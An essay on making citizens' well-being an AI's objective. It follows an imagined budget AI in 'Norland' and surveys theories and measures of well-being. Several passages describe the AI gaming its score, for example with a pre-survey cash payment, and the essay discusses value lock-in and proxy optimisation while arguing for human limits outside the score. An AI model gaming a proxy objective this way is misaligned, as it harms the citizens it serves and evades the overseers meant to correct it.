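# Giving an AI the goal of raising citizens' well-being: how to define well-being, and what to do when its definition changes

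## What it means to make citizens' well-being an AI's goal

Designers can give an artificial intelligence (AI) system the goal of making people's lives go well, much as they now give systems the goal of winning a game or keeping viewers watching. The idea draws on philosophers' long debate about what makes a life good, and on methods from welfare economics and survey research for measuring how people live and combining those measurements across many people. Before an AI can pursue this goal, someone must define well-being precisely, as a quantity for the system to raise.

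Well-being means what is good for a person in itself, as distinct from what merely leads to it. On most views, freedom from pain is part of well-being, while a salary is only a means to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Community Well-being* (Musikanski, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This definition includes both the quality of people's lives now and the natural, economic and social resources that will sustain their lives later. A well-being measure is a rule that turns data about people's lives into a score. The score is a proxy for well-being, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, and it may change with time, experience or influence.

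The objective of an AI system is the quantity that its designers build or instruct it to maximize. Engineers call it a reward, loss or cost, among other names. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, uses "objective function" for all of these, meaning a formula that gives a single number for how desirable an outcome is. Once a well-being measure becomes the objective, the system works to raise the score on that measure, which improves well-being only to the extent that the two rise together.

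### A country with a budget AI

In an imagined country called Norland, parliament fixes total spending at 100 billion crowns each year, and an AI system divides the money among hospitals, pensions, schools, housing, transport and other areas. Every October the statistics office surveys a sample of citizens, combines their answers with records of health, income and so on, and publishes a national well-being score. The AI has a model, fitted to past budgets and scores, that predicts the score W(x) for any division x of the money. The AI searches the divisions that add up to 100 billion and adopts the x with the highest W(x).

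Suppose the model predicts that a cash payment to every household in September will raise the October survey answers more than a year of extra nurses would. A finance official whose minister had asked her to "raise well-being" would see that the payment improves the answers more than it improves people's lives, and would leave it out or at least ask. The AI, working as designed, makes the payment because W(x) is higher with it. In a shorter essay, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* (2020), Stray compares such machines to the genie in the lamp and borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A person who sends a robot for coffee does not mean "at all costs", but a robot whose only objective is the coffee has no reason to limit the harm it does to get it. Norland's AI likewise has no reason to protect anything its score leaves out. If the score has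 no term for the survival of a minority language, then any cut to that language's schools that frees money for something in the score counts as an improvement.

A budget AI built on a modern language model could probably explain why the September payment is a cheat. The explanation would help only if the designers had the AI act on it, but Norland's designers have told their AI to maximise the score.

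Those designers have three choices to make, and none of them is a matter of engineering.

They must decide what counts as well-being: pleasant experience, satisfaction with one's life, getting what one wants, or goods such as health and friendship that may benefit people whether or not they ask for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, does not pick one theory and treats flourishing as several interacting elements. That stance is sensible for a research programme but harder for Norland to take, because the score needs a number for each element, and those numbers amount to a theory even if nobody states it.

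Whoever gives an AI this goal must decide how to combine dimensions of well-being and people. This requires weights, the numbers that fix how much one dimension, person or time counts against another. The weights determine, for example, how much schooling for the young makes up for a given loss of health among the old, and whether a gain to a miserable citizen counts for more than the same gain to a contented one.

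They must also decide whose values count when values change. Suppose Norlanders today value living near their families, and the score reflects this. In thirty years, their children may hold a different conception of well-being and care more about travel and solitude. The AI could keep using the old weights, which at the extreme would be value lock-in, where one generation's values stay in force for a very long time and can't be corrected. It could instead adopt the new weights, but by then it will have helped form the children's tastes through its budgets, which closed some village schools and opened some railway lines.

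### How close existing systems come

Governments have begun to use AI in budgeting, but for more modest tasks than raising citizens' well-being. Russia's finance ministry is running several pilots, none of which involves a well-being score. *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks ministries' spending requests and leaves the unusual cases to specialists, models that forecast revenue, and a tool that looks for duplicated measures in requests for extra money. The ministry wants AI fully integrated into its main work by the next budget cycle.

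*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocated social budgets for Spain and Germany. On average, the models gave health about 18.6% of the money, against roughly 27.5% in an OECD reference budget, and families 5.9%, against 9%. The paper interprets this as the models favouring what dominates public discussion over what dominates actual spending. Departing from existing spending isn't necessarily a mistake, since existing budgets carry decades of old commitments, but the difference suggests that a model will apply its own priorities if nobody specifies any.

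The closest thing to Norland's AI exists in simulation. *The AI Economist* (2021) describes a simulated economy in which artificial workers learn to maximise their after-tax benefit, while an AI planner learns to set taxes that maximise a social welfare function. Such a function combines many people's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. The researchers gave the planner two of these functions in turn. One adds up the workers' utilities with extra weight for the poor, and the other multiplies equality by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that in one four-worker version the planner beat a standard tax formula, developed by the economist Emmanuel Saez, by 8% on the weighted sum and by 12% on equality times productivity. The survey adds that which policy ranks best depends on the chosen welfare function and on the workers being limited to the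 actions the simulation allows.

*LLM Economist* (2025) uses a language model as the planner. The model's tax schedule raised simulated social welfare 93% above a baseline of United States taxes, and a conventional search that started from the model's solution reached 114%. So the maximising half of Norland's scheme works fairly well, at least in a toy economy. But the researchers wrote the workers' utility functions themselves, so they knew exactly how well each worker was doing. Norland has only a survey and some records from which to estimate its citizens' well-being.

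### Reporting, guiding and maximising

A country can use a well-being measure in three ways. Norland's statistics office could only publish the score, ministers could consult it when they argue about the budget, or the AI could maximise it. The same formula may serve all three uses, but the protection against its flaws differs. A flaw in a published statistic misleads readers. A minister who notices the flaw can overrule the score. An AI that maximises the score searches all the budgets open to it for the one that scores highest, so if the flaw makes a bad budget score well, the AI will tend to find that budget.

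Most of the practical work so far has been on reporting and guiding. IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional body, publishes an active standard called IEEE 7010 for assessing how AI systems affect human well-being. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe its twelve domains in their paper *IEEE 7010*. The domains range from mood and life satisfaction to work, government and the environment. A company that follows the standard asks users and other affected people how the product affects them, picks indicators for a dashboard, and collects data before and after release, both from users and from similar people who do not use the product. It then improves the product and repeats the process. The procedure does not combine the indicators into a total, so if the dashboard shows incomes rising and sleep getting worse, a person has to decide what to do. The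 document is a "recommended practice", which is less binding than a full standard, and when Schiff and colleagues wrote, there were no examples yet of anyone using it.

Stray goes further and proposes a process for tying a commercial AI system to community well-being: identify and involve the affected community, choose a metric, use it as a performance measure for managers or an objective for the algorithm (or both), and then evaluate and adapt. He reconstructs a case in which Facebook gave a metric first to its staff as a target and then to its algorithm. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and would aim for "meaningful social interactions", citing research that links relationships to well-being. Engineers then built a model to predict which posts would lead to such interactions, using a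 survey panel's reports of what had been meaningful, and added the prediction to the formula that ranks the News Feed. The ranking system now optimized for a predicted survey answer about a kind of interaction that earlier studies had associated with well-being, so its objective was several steps removed from well-being itself. Facebook estimated that a related change to its video product cut time on the site by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, but Stray found no public evaluation of whether anyone was better off, and no record that Facebook had consulted users about the metric.

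Of these proposals, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, August 2026) comes closest to Norland. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen want flourishing to be a main criterion of success for AI. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, combine these into a score F, and define a project's "Return on Flourishing" as the change in F divided by the resources spent. They also add safeguards for human decision-makers. A firm should normally scale up an AI system only if the return is positive compared with what would have happened anyway, no dimension falls below an agreed floor, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative does better. In their hypothetical example, AI raises a company's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and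 meaning in their work. The project does not pass, so the company has to redesign it.

The same paper also offers a formula for the machine:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, α and β are weights, and β approaches 1 as AI makes production abundant. The formula omits the floors and the protected groups. A system that maximises R will give up one unit of flourishing whenever it gains more than β/α units of profit in exchange. Removing profit would not solve the problem, because F is itself a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in financial well-being can offset a loss of friendship. The paper also uses one symbol for the weights on people and the weights on dimensions, though these are separate decisions. Although Ruan and colleagues put flourishing into the objective, they warn that their measure is not ready to operate autonomously as an AI's reward function, and that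 it should not become a single number whose maximisation overrides rights and duties.

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, explain some of this caution. They sort the difficulties of designing AI for well-being into four groups: modelling well-being in a particular setting, assessing it, designing interventions that improve it, and optimising for it so that the system stays aligned with well-being over time. Part of the trouble with the last is speed. Life satisfaction moves slowly and optimisation runs fast, so an algorithm that needs quick feedback drifts towards whatever feels good at the moment. A yearly budget is slower than a news feed, but it has the same weakness. Money for nursery schools may show up in adult lives twenty years later; the September payment shows up in October. The paper calls reducing well-being to a single metric seemingly impossible and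 in any case ill-advised, and recommends it as a guide with many dimensions. A minister can use a guide of that kind. Norland's AI, as designed, needs one number.

### The case for trying

The best argument for making well-being an AI's goal starts from what machines and institutions already maximise. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* likens competition in society to optimisation in an AI system, because both push towards a measurable stand-in for a vaguer goal. If that is right, a society that leaves well-being out of the objective will still be maximising money, output and attention.

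YouTube shows that attention can be a poor measure of well-being. Stray quotes Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, who argued for maximising watch time because viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute one. In 2016 alone, his engineers found around 150 small changes that increased watch time. By that metric, a person who watches until three in the morning and regrets it counts as a success. By 2016 YouTube had also begun asking users whether they were satisfied, and Google has since acknowledged that longer viewing does not mean a positive experience. Weighing more than watch time did not have to reduce it for long. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid videos, watch time was down half a percent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

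Money and output are better measures of well-being than watch time, since poverty plainly makes lives worse. Yet Ruan and colleagues point to evidence that income above a moderate level brings diminishing returns in well-being, and neither measure would reflect the losses of the workers in their example. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is at least a direct question about well-being. According to Stray, the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and are similarly reliable across cultures. He argues that large-scale optimisation is already happening and that, although we are certain to make mistakes if we try to steer it towards happiness, "doing nothing is also a mistake."

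This seems right about platforms, but it applies less well to Norland. YouTube already had a maximiser, so replacing watch time with a closer proxy was likely to be a gain. Norland would be replacing a finance ministry, where people argue, read letters from the public and drop a target when it produces absurd results. Ministers also chase growth figures and votes, and a well-being score might improve their decisions a good deal. But even if the score is a better proxy than national income, a maximiser pursuing it can do more damage than a minister pursuing national income. Stray's answer to bad metrics is that humans supervise the system and can change the objective. At a technology company, those humans are a product team. In Norland, somebody would need the authority to change the score and would have to notice in time that it had gone wrong, even while the published number was rising.

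## Theories of well-being, and what each would tell the AI to do

To notice that the score has gone wrong while it is still rising, Norlanders need some idea of well-being that doesn't come from the score. Philosophers usually sort such ideas into the three families that Derek Parfit described in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one. Desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

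The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes which things make a life good from what makes those things good, and a theory of well-being has to cover both. A hedonist and a desire theorist may agree that a retired Norlander is better off for an old friendship, the hedonist because she enjoys it and the desire theorist because she wants it. Their disagreement matters far more for an AI that maximises well-being than it does in conversation, because the reason something counts determines what can replace it. If friendship counts only because it is pleasant, the AI can replace it with anything equally pleasant and cheaper.

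### Hedonism

Hedonism is the view that a person's well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, and in nothing else. Pleasure here means any experience that feels good, so it includes solving a problem or reading a novel. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in the late eighteenth century, the value of a pleasure depended on its intensity and its duration. If h(t) stands for how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with pain as a negative number, then the well-being in a life of length T is

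W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who doesn't enjoy it at all. Parfit describes how some hedonists reach this view. They imagine that a supposed good, such as knowledge, brings a person no enjoyment and that the person has no wish for it to continue, then ask whether it would still be good. They answer no, and conclude that its value lay in the enjoyment and the wish.

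An AI that strictly followed hedonism would do Norland a lot of good by funding pain clinics and treatment for depression, because severe suffering greatly reduces total well-being. But it would also look for cheap substitutes. Most Norlanders don't go to hospital in a given year, and a good hospital meanwhile benefits them by reassuring them. If an advertising campaign reassured them just as well for a tenth of the money, the AI would fund the campaign instead.

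Under Bentham's formula, a faint pleasure can also outweigh an intense one if it lasts long enough. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 100 a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's life is worth more in total after 800,000 years. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, and that people who have experienced both kinds can judge which is higher. Critics reply that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, and not because it is more pleasant, then pleasure is no longer the only thing that counts in the theory. Applying Mill's theory in Norland would also require somebody to rank pleasures such as opera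 and football.

The most famous objection comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an "experience machine". A person plugged into it floats in a tank while the machine stimulates their brain to produce whatever experiences they would most like. They might experience writing a great novel, without knowing that the novel isn't real. If pleasure is all that matters for well-being, people should plug in for life. Nozick thought this would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If Norland could build such machines cheaply, a hedonist AI would spend most of the budget on them.

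For decades many philosophers thought the experience machine refuted hedonism and similar theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions a list of twenty-eight scholars who wrote that it did. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. In Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), 84% of the 79 students who answered Nozick's question preferred reality.

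Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment by asking undergraduates whether they would want to leave if they learned that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they were in a maximum security prison in real life, and only 50% when they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributes these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives another example of this bias, in which researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap for free, but only about 10% did. If people refuse Nozick's machine because it isn't the life they already have, their refusal is poor evidence that reality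 matters in itself.

De Brigard's numbers are less decisive than they look, because each version had only 24 participants, so the Monaco result rests on twelve people, and he never asked the same groups Nozick's original question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13% figure and omits that those participants were told their real life was in prison, which is a good reason to stay in the machine even without any bias.

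Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55% thought Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that someone who values both pleasure and reality could give that answer, since the machine offered Boris much more pleasure. When Rowland changed the story to make both lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The survey didn't offer the answer a hedonist should give, "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 explained their choice that way.

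So most people seem to care somewhat about reality and a good deal more about pleasure. This counts against strict hedonism, although a survey of people's preferences can't prove what is good for them. Some of the attachment to reality may really be attachment to other people. In Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*), 42% of 140 American online participants thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. In a second group, asked to imagine that all their family and friends had accepted places in their own machines, 68% thought so. If Norlanders are similar, each person who plugs in makes others easier to persuade.

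Hedonists can also reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a book while checking how much they are enjoying it. The belief that real achievements matter for their own sake may therefore be an illusion that produces more pleasure overall. That may be right about individuals, but it doesn't protect Norland, because the AI does the calculating and citizens can lose themselves in whatever it supplies.

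### Desire theories

On a desire theory, a person's well-being consists in having their desires fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the thing the person wants really happens, whether or not they find out. Someone who wants to write a great novel but only seems to write one inside a machine has not got what they wanted. The theory therefore avoids Nozick's objection for most people, though it implies that the minority who want to plug in would be better off doing so.

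The best argument for desire theories is that they let each person decide what makes their own life go well. But economics explains their dominance better than this argument does. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices.

In the version that Parfit calls summative, each fulfilled desire adds to the total and each unfulfilled one subtracts from it, in proportion to its strength:

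W = Σ sᵢfᵢ

Here sᵢ is the strength of desire i, and fᵢ is +1 if the desire is fulfilled and −1 if it is not. An AI with this objective would find out what Norlanders want and how badly, and pay for whatever fulfils the most desire per crown. It would gain nothing by advertising bad hospitals as good ones, because people want good hospitals, not just the belief that they have them. But it would accept people's wants as they are, including their bias towards whatever they already have. In one field study that Weijers cites, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with an expensive, reliable service preferred to keep it, and about 60% of those with a cheap, unreliable service preferred to keep theirs.

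Some desires seem to have nothing to do with the well-being of the person who has them. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping very much that the stranger recovers, and never hearing of him again. The stranger recovers. If every desire counts, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe. He therefore considers a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. It is not always obvious which desires those are. If an exile wants his children to flourish, the theory treats this as a desire about their lives. But if he also worked hard to be a good parent, and his mistakes ruin their lives, his own life has gone worse even if he never learns of it. Norland would need to make the same distinction. Many citizens may want wolves to survive in forests they will never visit. Under the Success Theory, the AI has no reason to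 spend money on protecting the wolves for those citizens' sake, though parliament might have other reasons to do so.

Addiction is a harder problem for the summative version. In Parfit's example, someone offers to inject you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor harmful, but that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will always have a free supply. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 50, and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 10. After a year of satisfied desires, the sum is 365 × 50 − 10 = 18,240 in favour of the injection, though you have gained nothing. A budget AI using this formula would rate the drug an excellent investment, because it creates many strong desires that the state can satisfy for almost nothing.

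Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, as Parfit shows. A person in agony strongly wants it to end and would rather not have that desire, so a theory that ignored it would imply that agony isn't bad for them. Parfit prefers to count only global desires, meaning desires about one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. Your preference for a life without addiction would then count, and your morning cravings wouldn't count separately. This version gives sensible answers but less guidance to a finance ministry, because a wish for a quiet life near one's family doesn't settle how much to spend on railways.

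People's desires, even those about their whole lives, can also rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of those lives. (His case is close to an adaptive preference, in which a person adjusts their wants to restricted options.) Many desire theorists therefore appeal to informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts.

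An AI could predict what each citizen would want if they knew more, but a desire theorist can't approve of providing it until the citizen actually wants it. Suppose the monk would want to be a gardener if he were informed, but doesn't want it now. Moving him to the garden fulfils no desire that he has, and anyone who insists that it benefits him anyway has adopted an objective-list theory. An AI following the informed version of desire theory would spend its budget on informing people, and wait until they want something before providing it.

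Even fully informed desires may be a poor guide to well-being. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined a person who spends his life counting blades of grass. In a later version, a brilliant mathematician knows everything about her options and still most wants to count the grass on Harvard's lawns. Committed desire theorists accept that, if she isn't suffering from some neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. Parfit adds the case of a person whose informed preference is to hurt others as much as possible without being caught. A few grass-counters would do Norland little harm, but the example points to an older objection, which goes back to Aristotle, that people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing. If so, desire theories get the order backwards when they say that wanting something is what makes it good for us.

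### Objective lists and capabilities

An objective list theorist says that several things are good for people in themselves, whether or not people want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity. This theory directly explains what is wrong in the cases that are difficult for other theories. The person in the tank has no real achievements, the addict gains nothing on the list, and the mathematician is wasting her talent.

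Norland's AI would include each item as a term in its formula and make the total as high as it could. It would build schools and museums even where nobody had asked for them. If compulsory evening classes raised knowledge more cheaply than voluntary ones, it would make attendance compulsory.

Theorists have only their considered judgement to decide what belongs on the list, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same is true of hedonists and desire theorists. Some try to derive the list from a principle. Perfectionists include whatever develops human nature, and others include what meets basic needs. A principle like this helps only if people agree about human nature or needs. In Norland a committee would probably write the list, and its members would probably be educated people who think highly of knowledge.

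Critics call the objective-list theory élitist because it overrides people's own judgement about what is good for them. One reply is to add autonomy to the list. Another is to accept the charge, since a theory can be élitist and true. A third is that a view about what is good for people doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. For example, a person can believe that opera would do the neighbours more good than television and still think that the state should leave them alone.

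That third reply works for philosophers and ministers, but if an AI's only instruction is to raise the score, the theory of the good also determines what it does. Adding autonomy to the score as one more item doesn't quite fix this, because the AI will still give up some autonomy for a large enough gain in knowledge. If Norlanders want a right to refuse, they have to put it outside the score, as a limit on what the AI may do.

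The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, offers a better answer to the charge. Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy* describes the approach as roughly equating well-being with how free people are to eat properly, get an education, travel, marry and pursue other human goals. In Sen's illustration, a wealthy person who fasts and a poor person who starves may eat equally little, but only the wealthy person could have eaten more. An AI with this objective would fund the evening classes, put them where people can reach them, and accept it if nobody came.

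The capability approach protects choice much better than a plain list does, but it still needs a list of capabilities. Nussbaum proposed one with ten entries, while Sen preferred to leave the selection to public debate. Capabilities are also harder to measure, because the AI must work out why people don't use an option. Empty seats may mean that Norlanders aren't interested in history, or that the last bus leaves at six. Young children are a further complication, since what matters for a four-year-old is largely whether she is actually fed and taught.

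### Mixed theories, and the view that there is no single theory

Parfit ends by describing, without endorsing, a theory that combines the others. The hedonists' test for knowledge, he points out, assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Perhaps knowledge without any enjoyment is worth nothing, and enjoyment of worthless things is worth nothing, but knowledge that a person wants and enjoys is worth a great deal. One simple way to write this is to multiply instead of adding:

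W = Σ gᵢeᵢ

Here gᵢ is how much of good i the person has, and eᵢ is how much they want and enjoy it. Life in the experience machine scores close to zero because the achievements are missing, and compulsory classes for people who hate them score zero as well. This fits most people's reactions better than any of the pure theories. The problem of who writes the list remains, and the AI can now also raise the score by making people fonder of what they already have. A good teacher does this too, but a drug that made pupils love school would score just as well.

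Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, doubts that one theory of well-being should serve every purpose. Most philosophers assume that a single account holds for everyone. A more relaxed position is that well-being is one concept realised in different ways, so that a small child does well by forming attachments and an adult by carrying out projects. Alexandrova goes further and argues that the word refers to different concepts in different contexts. When her city council tries to improve the well-being of people in Cambridge, it should do something quite different from what her therapist or a close friend does. "Citizen well-being is not just an addition of all the individual well-beings," she told the podcast Hear This Idea. Her view still allows for expertise about well-being and doesn't make it a matter of taste. She calls for "mid-level" theories, each fitted to a particular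 kind of person and situation, such as children or patients in palliative care.

If Alexandrova is right, Norland has a problem with the design of its AI as well as with its choice of theory. Norland's score adds the comfort of dying patients to the progress of toddlers, and on her view these may not be amounts of the same thing. The finance ministry could answer that it already trades hospices against nurseries every year, so some exchange rate exists whatever philosophers think. That is true, but the rate comes from parliament's decision about what to fund, which parliament can change next year, and it need not measure anything. Alexandrova also makes the related political objection that expert-led policy of this kind "does well-being at people, not with people."

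### A billion crowns left over

Suppose Norland has a billion crowns left and three proposals for spending it. The first is a new drug that lifts people's mood every day without side effects or addiction. The second is a subsidy for summer cabins, the thing citizens ask for most often. The third is evening classes in history and mathematics, which would teach people a lot, but few have requested them.

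If the drug gives the most pleasure per crown, the hedonist AI buys the drug. The AI with an objective list pays for the classes. The desire-based AI pays for the cabins, unless it finds that people want the drug more, which they might. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, found that 29% were in favour of the machine, while 53% were in favour of an "experience pill", which changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world around them.

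In ordinary life the theories disagree much less. People mostly want things that are worth having, and they tend to enjoy getting what they want. Clean water and decent working hours improve well-being under all three theories, so ministers have good reason to act before philosophers agree. But this agreement depends on the options people usually face. An AI that searches all possible budgets for the one that maximizes a single theory's measure of well-being has no reason to keep the other two measures high.

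The theories can disagree even about health care. Suppose an old man has a painful hip, and painkillers for life would cost much less than an operation and leave him just as content, though still in his chair. A hedonist AI would prescribe the painkillers. A desire-based AI would operate if he badly wants to walk. An AI whose list of goods includes physical ability might operate even if he would rather be left alone.

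The three theories agree most reliably about the worst conditions, such as hunger, and about small changes to budgets. Parliament could therefore forbid the AI to change any budget line by more than 2% a year. This would rule out some large reforms that all three theories favour, and it wouldn't stop the AI from raising or cutting the same line every year. A line that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, so the limit mainly gives Norlanders time to notice how the budget is changing.

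## Turning well-being into data: survey answers, living conditions and values in money

Norland's statistics office can't directly observe pleasure, fulfilled desires or a worthwhile life, but it can ask people questions, look up records and study what people choose. Which of these data it needs depends on the theory of well-being it uses.

### Questions about a life and about a day

The most common measure is life satisfaction. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The British finance ministry's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (HM Treasury, 2021), written for officials who assess spending proposals, lists this question with three others. They ask how worthwhile people find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. The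 Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, is a similar measure. People imagine a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step is the worst, and say which step they are on.

None of the three families of theory equates well-being with an answer to these questions, but desire theories come closest. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, state the assumption that would connect survey answers to preferences: a person reports at least as much satisfaction with one life as with another exactly when they like it at least as much. Even if that holds, it only allows comparisons within one person. In their example, Anne is an optimist and Bob is a pessimist, and both would rather have Bob's life than Anne's, but Anne may still report higher satisfaction. An AI that directed help to the people with the lowest scores would then help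 Bob, although both think he has the better life.

A hedonist would rather know how people feel from hour to hour. In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as the journey to work or dinner, and rate their feelings in each one. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments to rate how they feel. Multiplying each episode's rating by its length and adding the results gives Bentham's integral for the day. For example, an hour's commute at −1 and two hours of dinner at +3 together add 5 to the day's total.

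The two kinds of question measure different things. HM Treasury recommends measures of momentary feeling for brief events such as a trip to the cinema, which may make people happy without changing their overall life satisfaction. It recommends life satisfaction for lasting changes such as flooding or noise. The parents of a newborn might report feeling bad for most of the day and still rate their life satisfaction at 9, and a hedonist and a desire theorist would disagree about which score better reflects their well-being.

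### Living conditions and equivalent income

Someone who holds an objective-list theory can measure well-being without asking for people's opinions, using figures a statistics office can collect, such as years of schooling, life expectancy, crimes and damp houses. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which the capability approach inspired, combines income, health and education in this way. People's moods don't affect such figures, but somebody has to choose the items and their weights, and Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made theory that would settle how to combine them. The figures can also mislead. Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* that household spending rises when food becomes more expensive, which can look like a higher standard of living.

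Equivalent income uses the same facts about people's conditions but lets each person decide how much they matter. Take a person with income y and health b, and choose a reference level of health b̃, usually full health. The equivalent income y* is the income that would make the person indifferent between two situations:

(y, b) ~ (y*, b̃)

Suppose Kari earns 500,000 crowns a year and has chronic back pain. She would be equally content with 350,000 crowns and no pain, so she would pay up to 150,000 to be healthy, and her equivalent income is 350,000. Per has the same pain and earns 420,000. The pain bothers him less and he would pay only up to 20,000 to be rid of it, so his equivalent income is 400,000. An index of income and health ranks Kari above Per because she earns more and their health is the same, while equivalent income ranks Per above Kari. If Kari is a cheerful person who reports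 a life satisfaction of 8 and Per reports 6, ranking them by life satisfaction puts Kari first.

The ranking also depends on the reference level. If the office took back pain as the reference instead of full health, the equivalent incomes would be the actual ones, and Kari would rank as better off. Adler and Decancq report an argument for full health: comparing incomes alone seems acceptable among people who are all healthy, but among the sick it matters how much each person minds being sick. That is reasonable for health, but it's harder to say what the reference should be for friendship or free time, and some economists would let it differ from person to person.

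In practice, researchers often estimate these trade-offs from life satisfaction surveys, using statistics to correct for people like Anne, who give high answers whatever happens. Who counts as badly off depends heavily on the measure. In one study that Adler and Decancq cite, the people with the lowest life satisfaction had better health, nicer houses and higher spending than the people with the lowest equivalent incomes. If one version of Norland's AI used life satisfaction and another used equivalent income, they would send money to different households, even though both were instructed to help the worst off.

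### A price for a point of satisfaction

Officials prefer a single unit for comparing projects such as a hospital and a railway. Britain uses the WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000.

The lower figure comes from health policy. The British government already valued a year of life in full health at £70,158 in 2019 prices. Healthy people report a life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life at 1 is about as bad as being dead. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, and £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023. The assumption about death rests on little evidence. In a small British survey, the level at which people were indifferent between living and dying was nearer 2, and using 2 instead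 of 1 would raise the value of a WELLBY to £11,693. The higher figure comes from the relationship between income and satisfaction. Dividing average earnings of £30,673 by the estimated effect of income, 1.96, gives £15,649. The official £13,000 is the rounded midpoint of £10,023 and £15,649.

The satisfaction score assigned to death matters even when well-being isn't converted into money. Keeping a person with a satisfaction of 5 alive for another year adds five WELLBYs if death counts as 0, but only three if it counts as 2. With the higher score for death, a budget AI would move money from heart surgery to parks.

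Suppose a British city has £10 million for one of two schemes. For a year, the first would keep 1,500 people in work who would otherwise be unemployed. The second would pay for visits to lonely people and move 2,000 of them from moderate to mild loneliness for a year. Among the studies HM Treasury lists, one finds that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, and another associates a move from moderate to mild loneliness with a gain of 0.7 points.

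- Jobs: 1,500 × 0.46 = 690 WELLBYs, worth £8.97 million
- Visits: 2,000 × 0.7 = 1,400 WELLBYs, worth £18.2 million

The visits win easily on these figures, but both figures are doubtful. The 0.46 leaves out the effect of lost wages, because it comes from comparing people with the same income. If each job also adds £10,000 in output, the jobs scheme is worth about £24 million, more than the visits. The 0.7 is doubtful because unhappiness may also cause loneliness, and HM Treasury calls the causality unclear. If loneliness causes only half of the difference, the visits produce 700 WELLBYs, almost the same as the jobs scheme without counting wages.

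An AI that ranked ten thousand schemes by such estimates would tend to choose the ones whose benefits researchers had overestimated.

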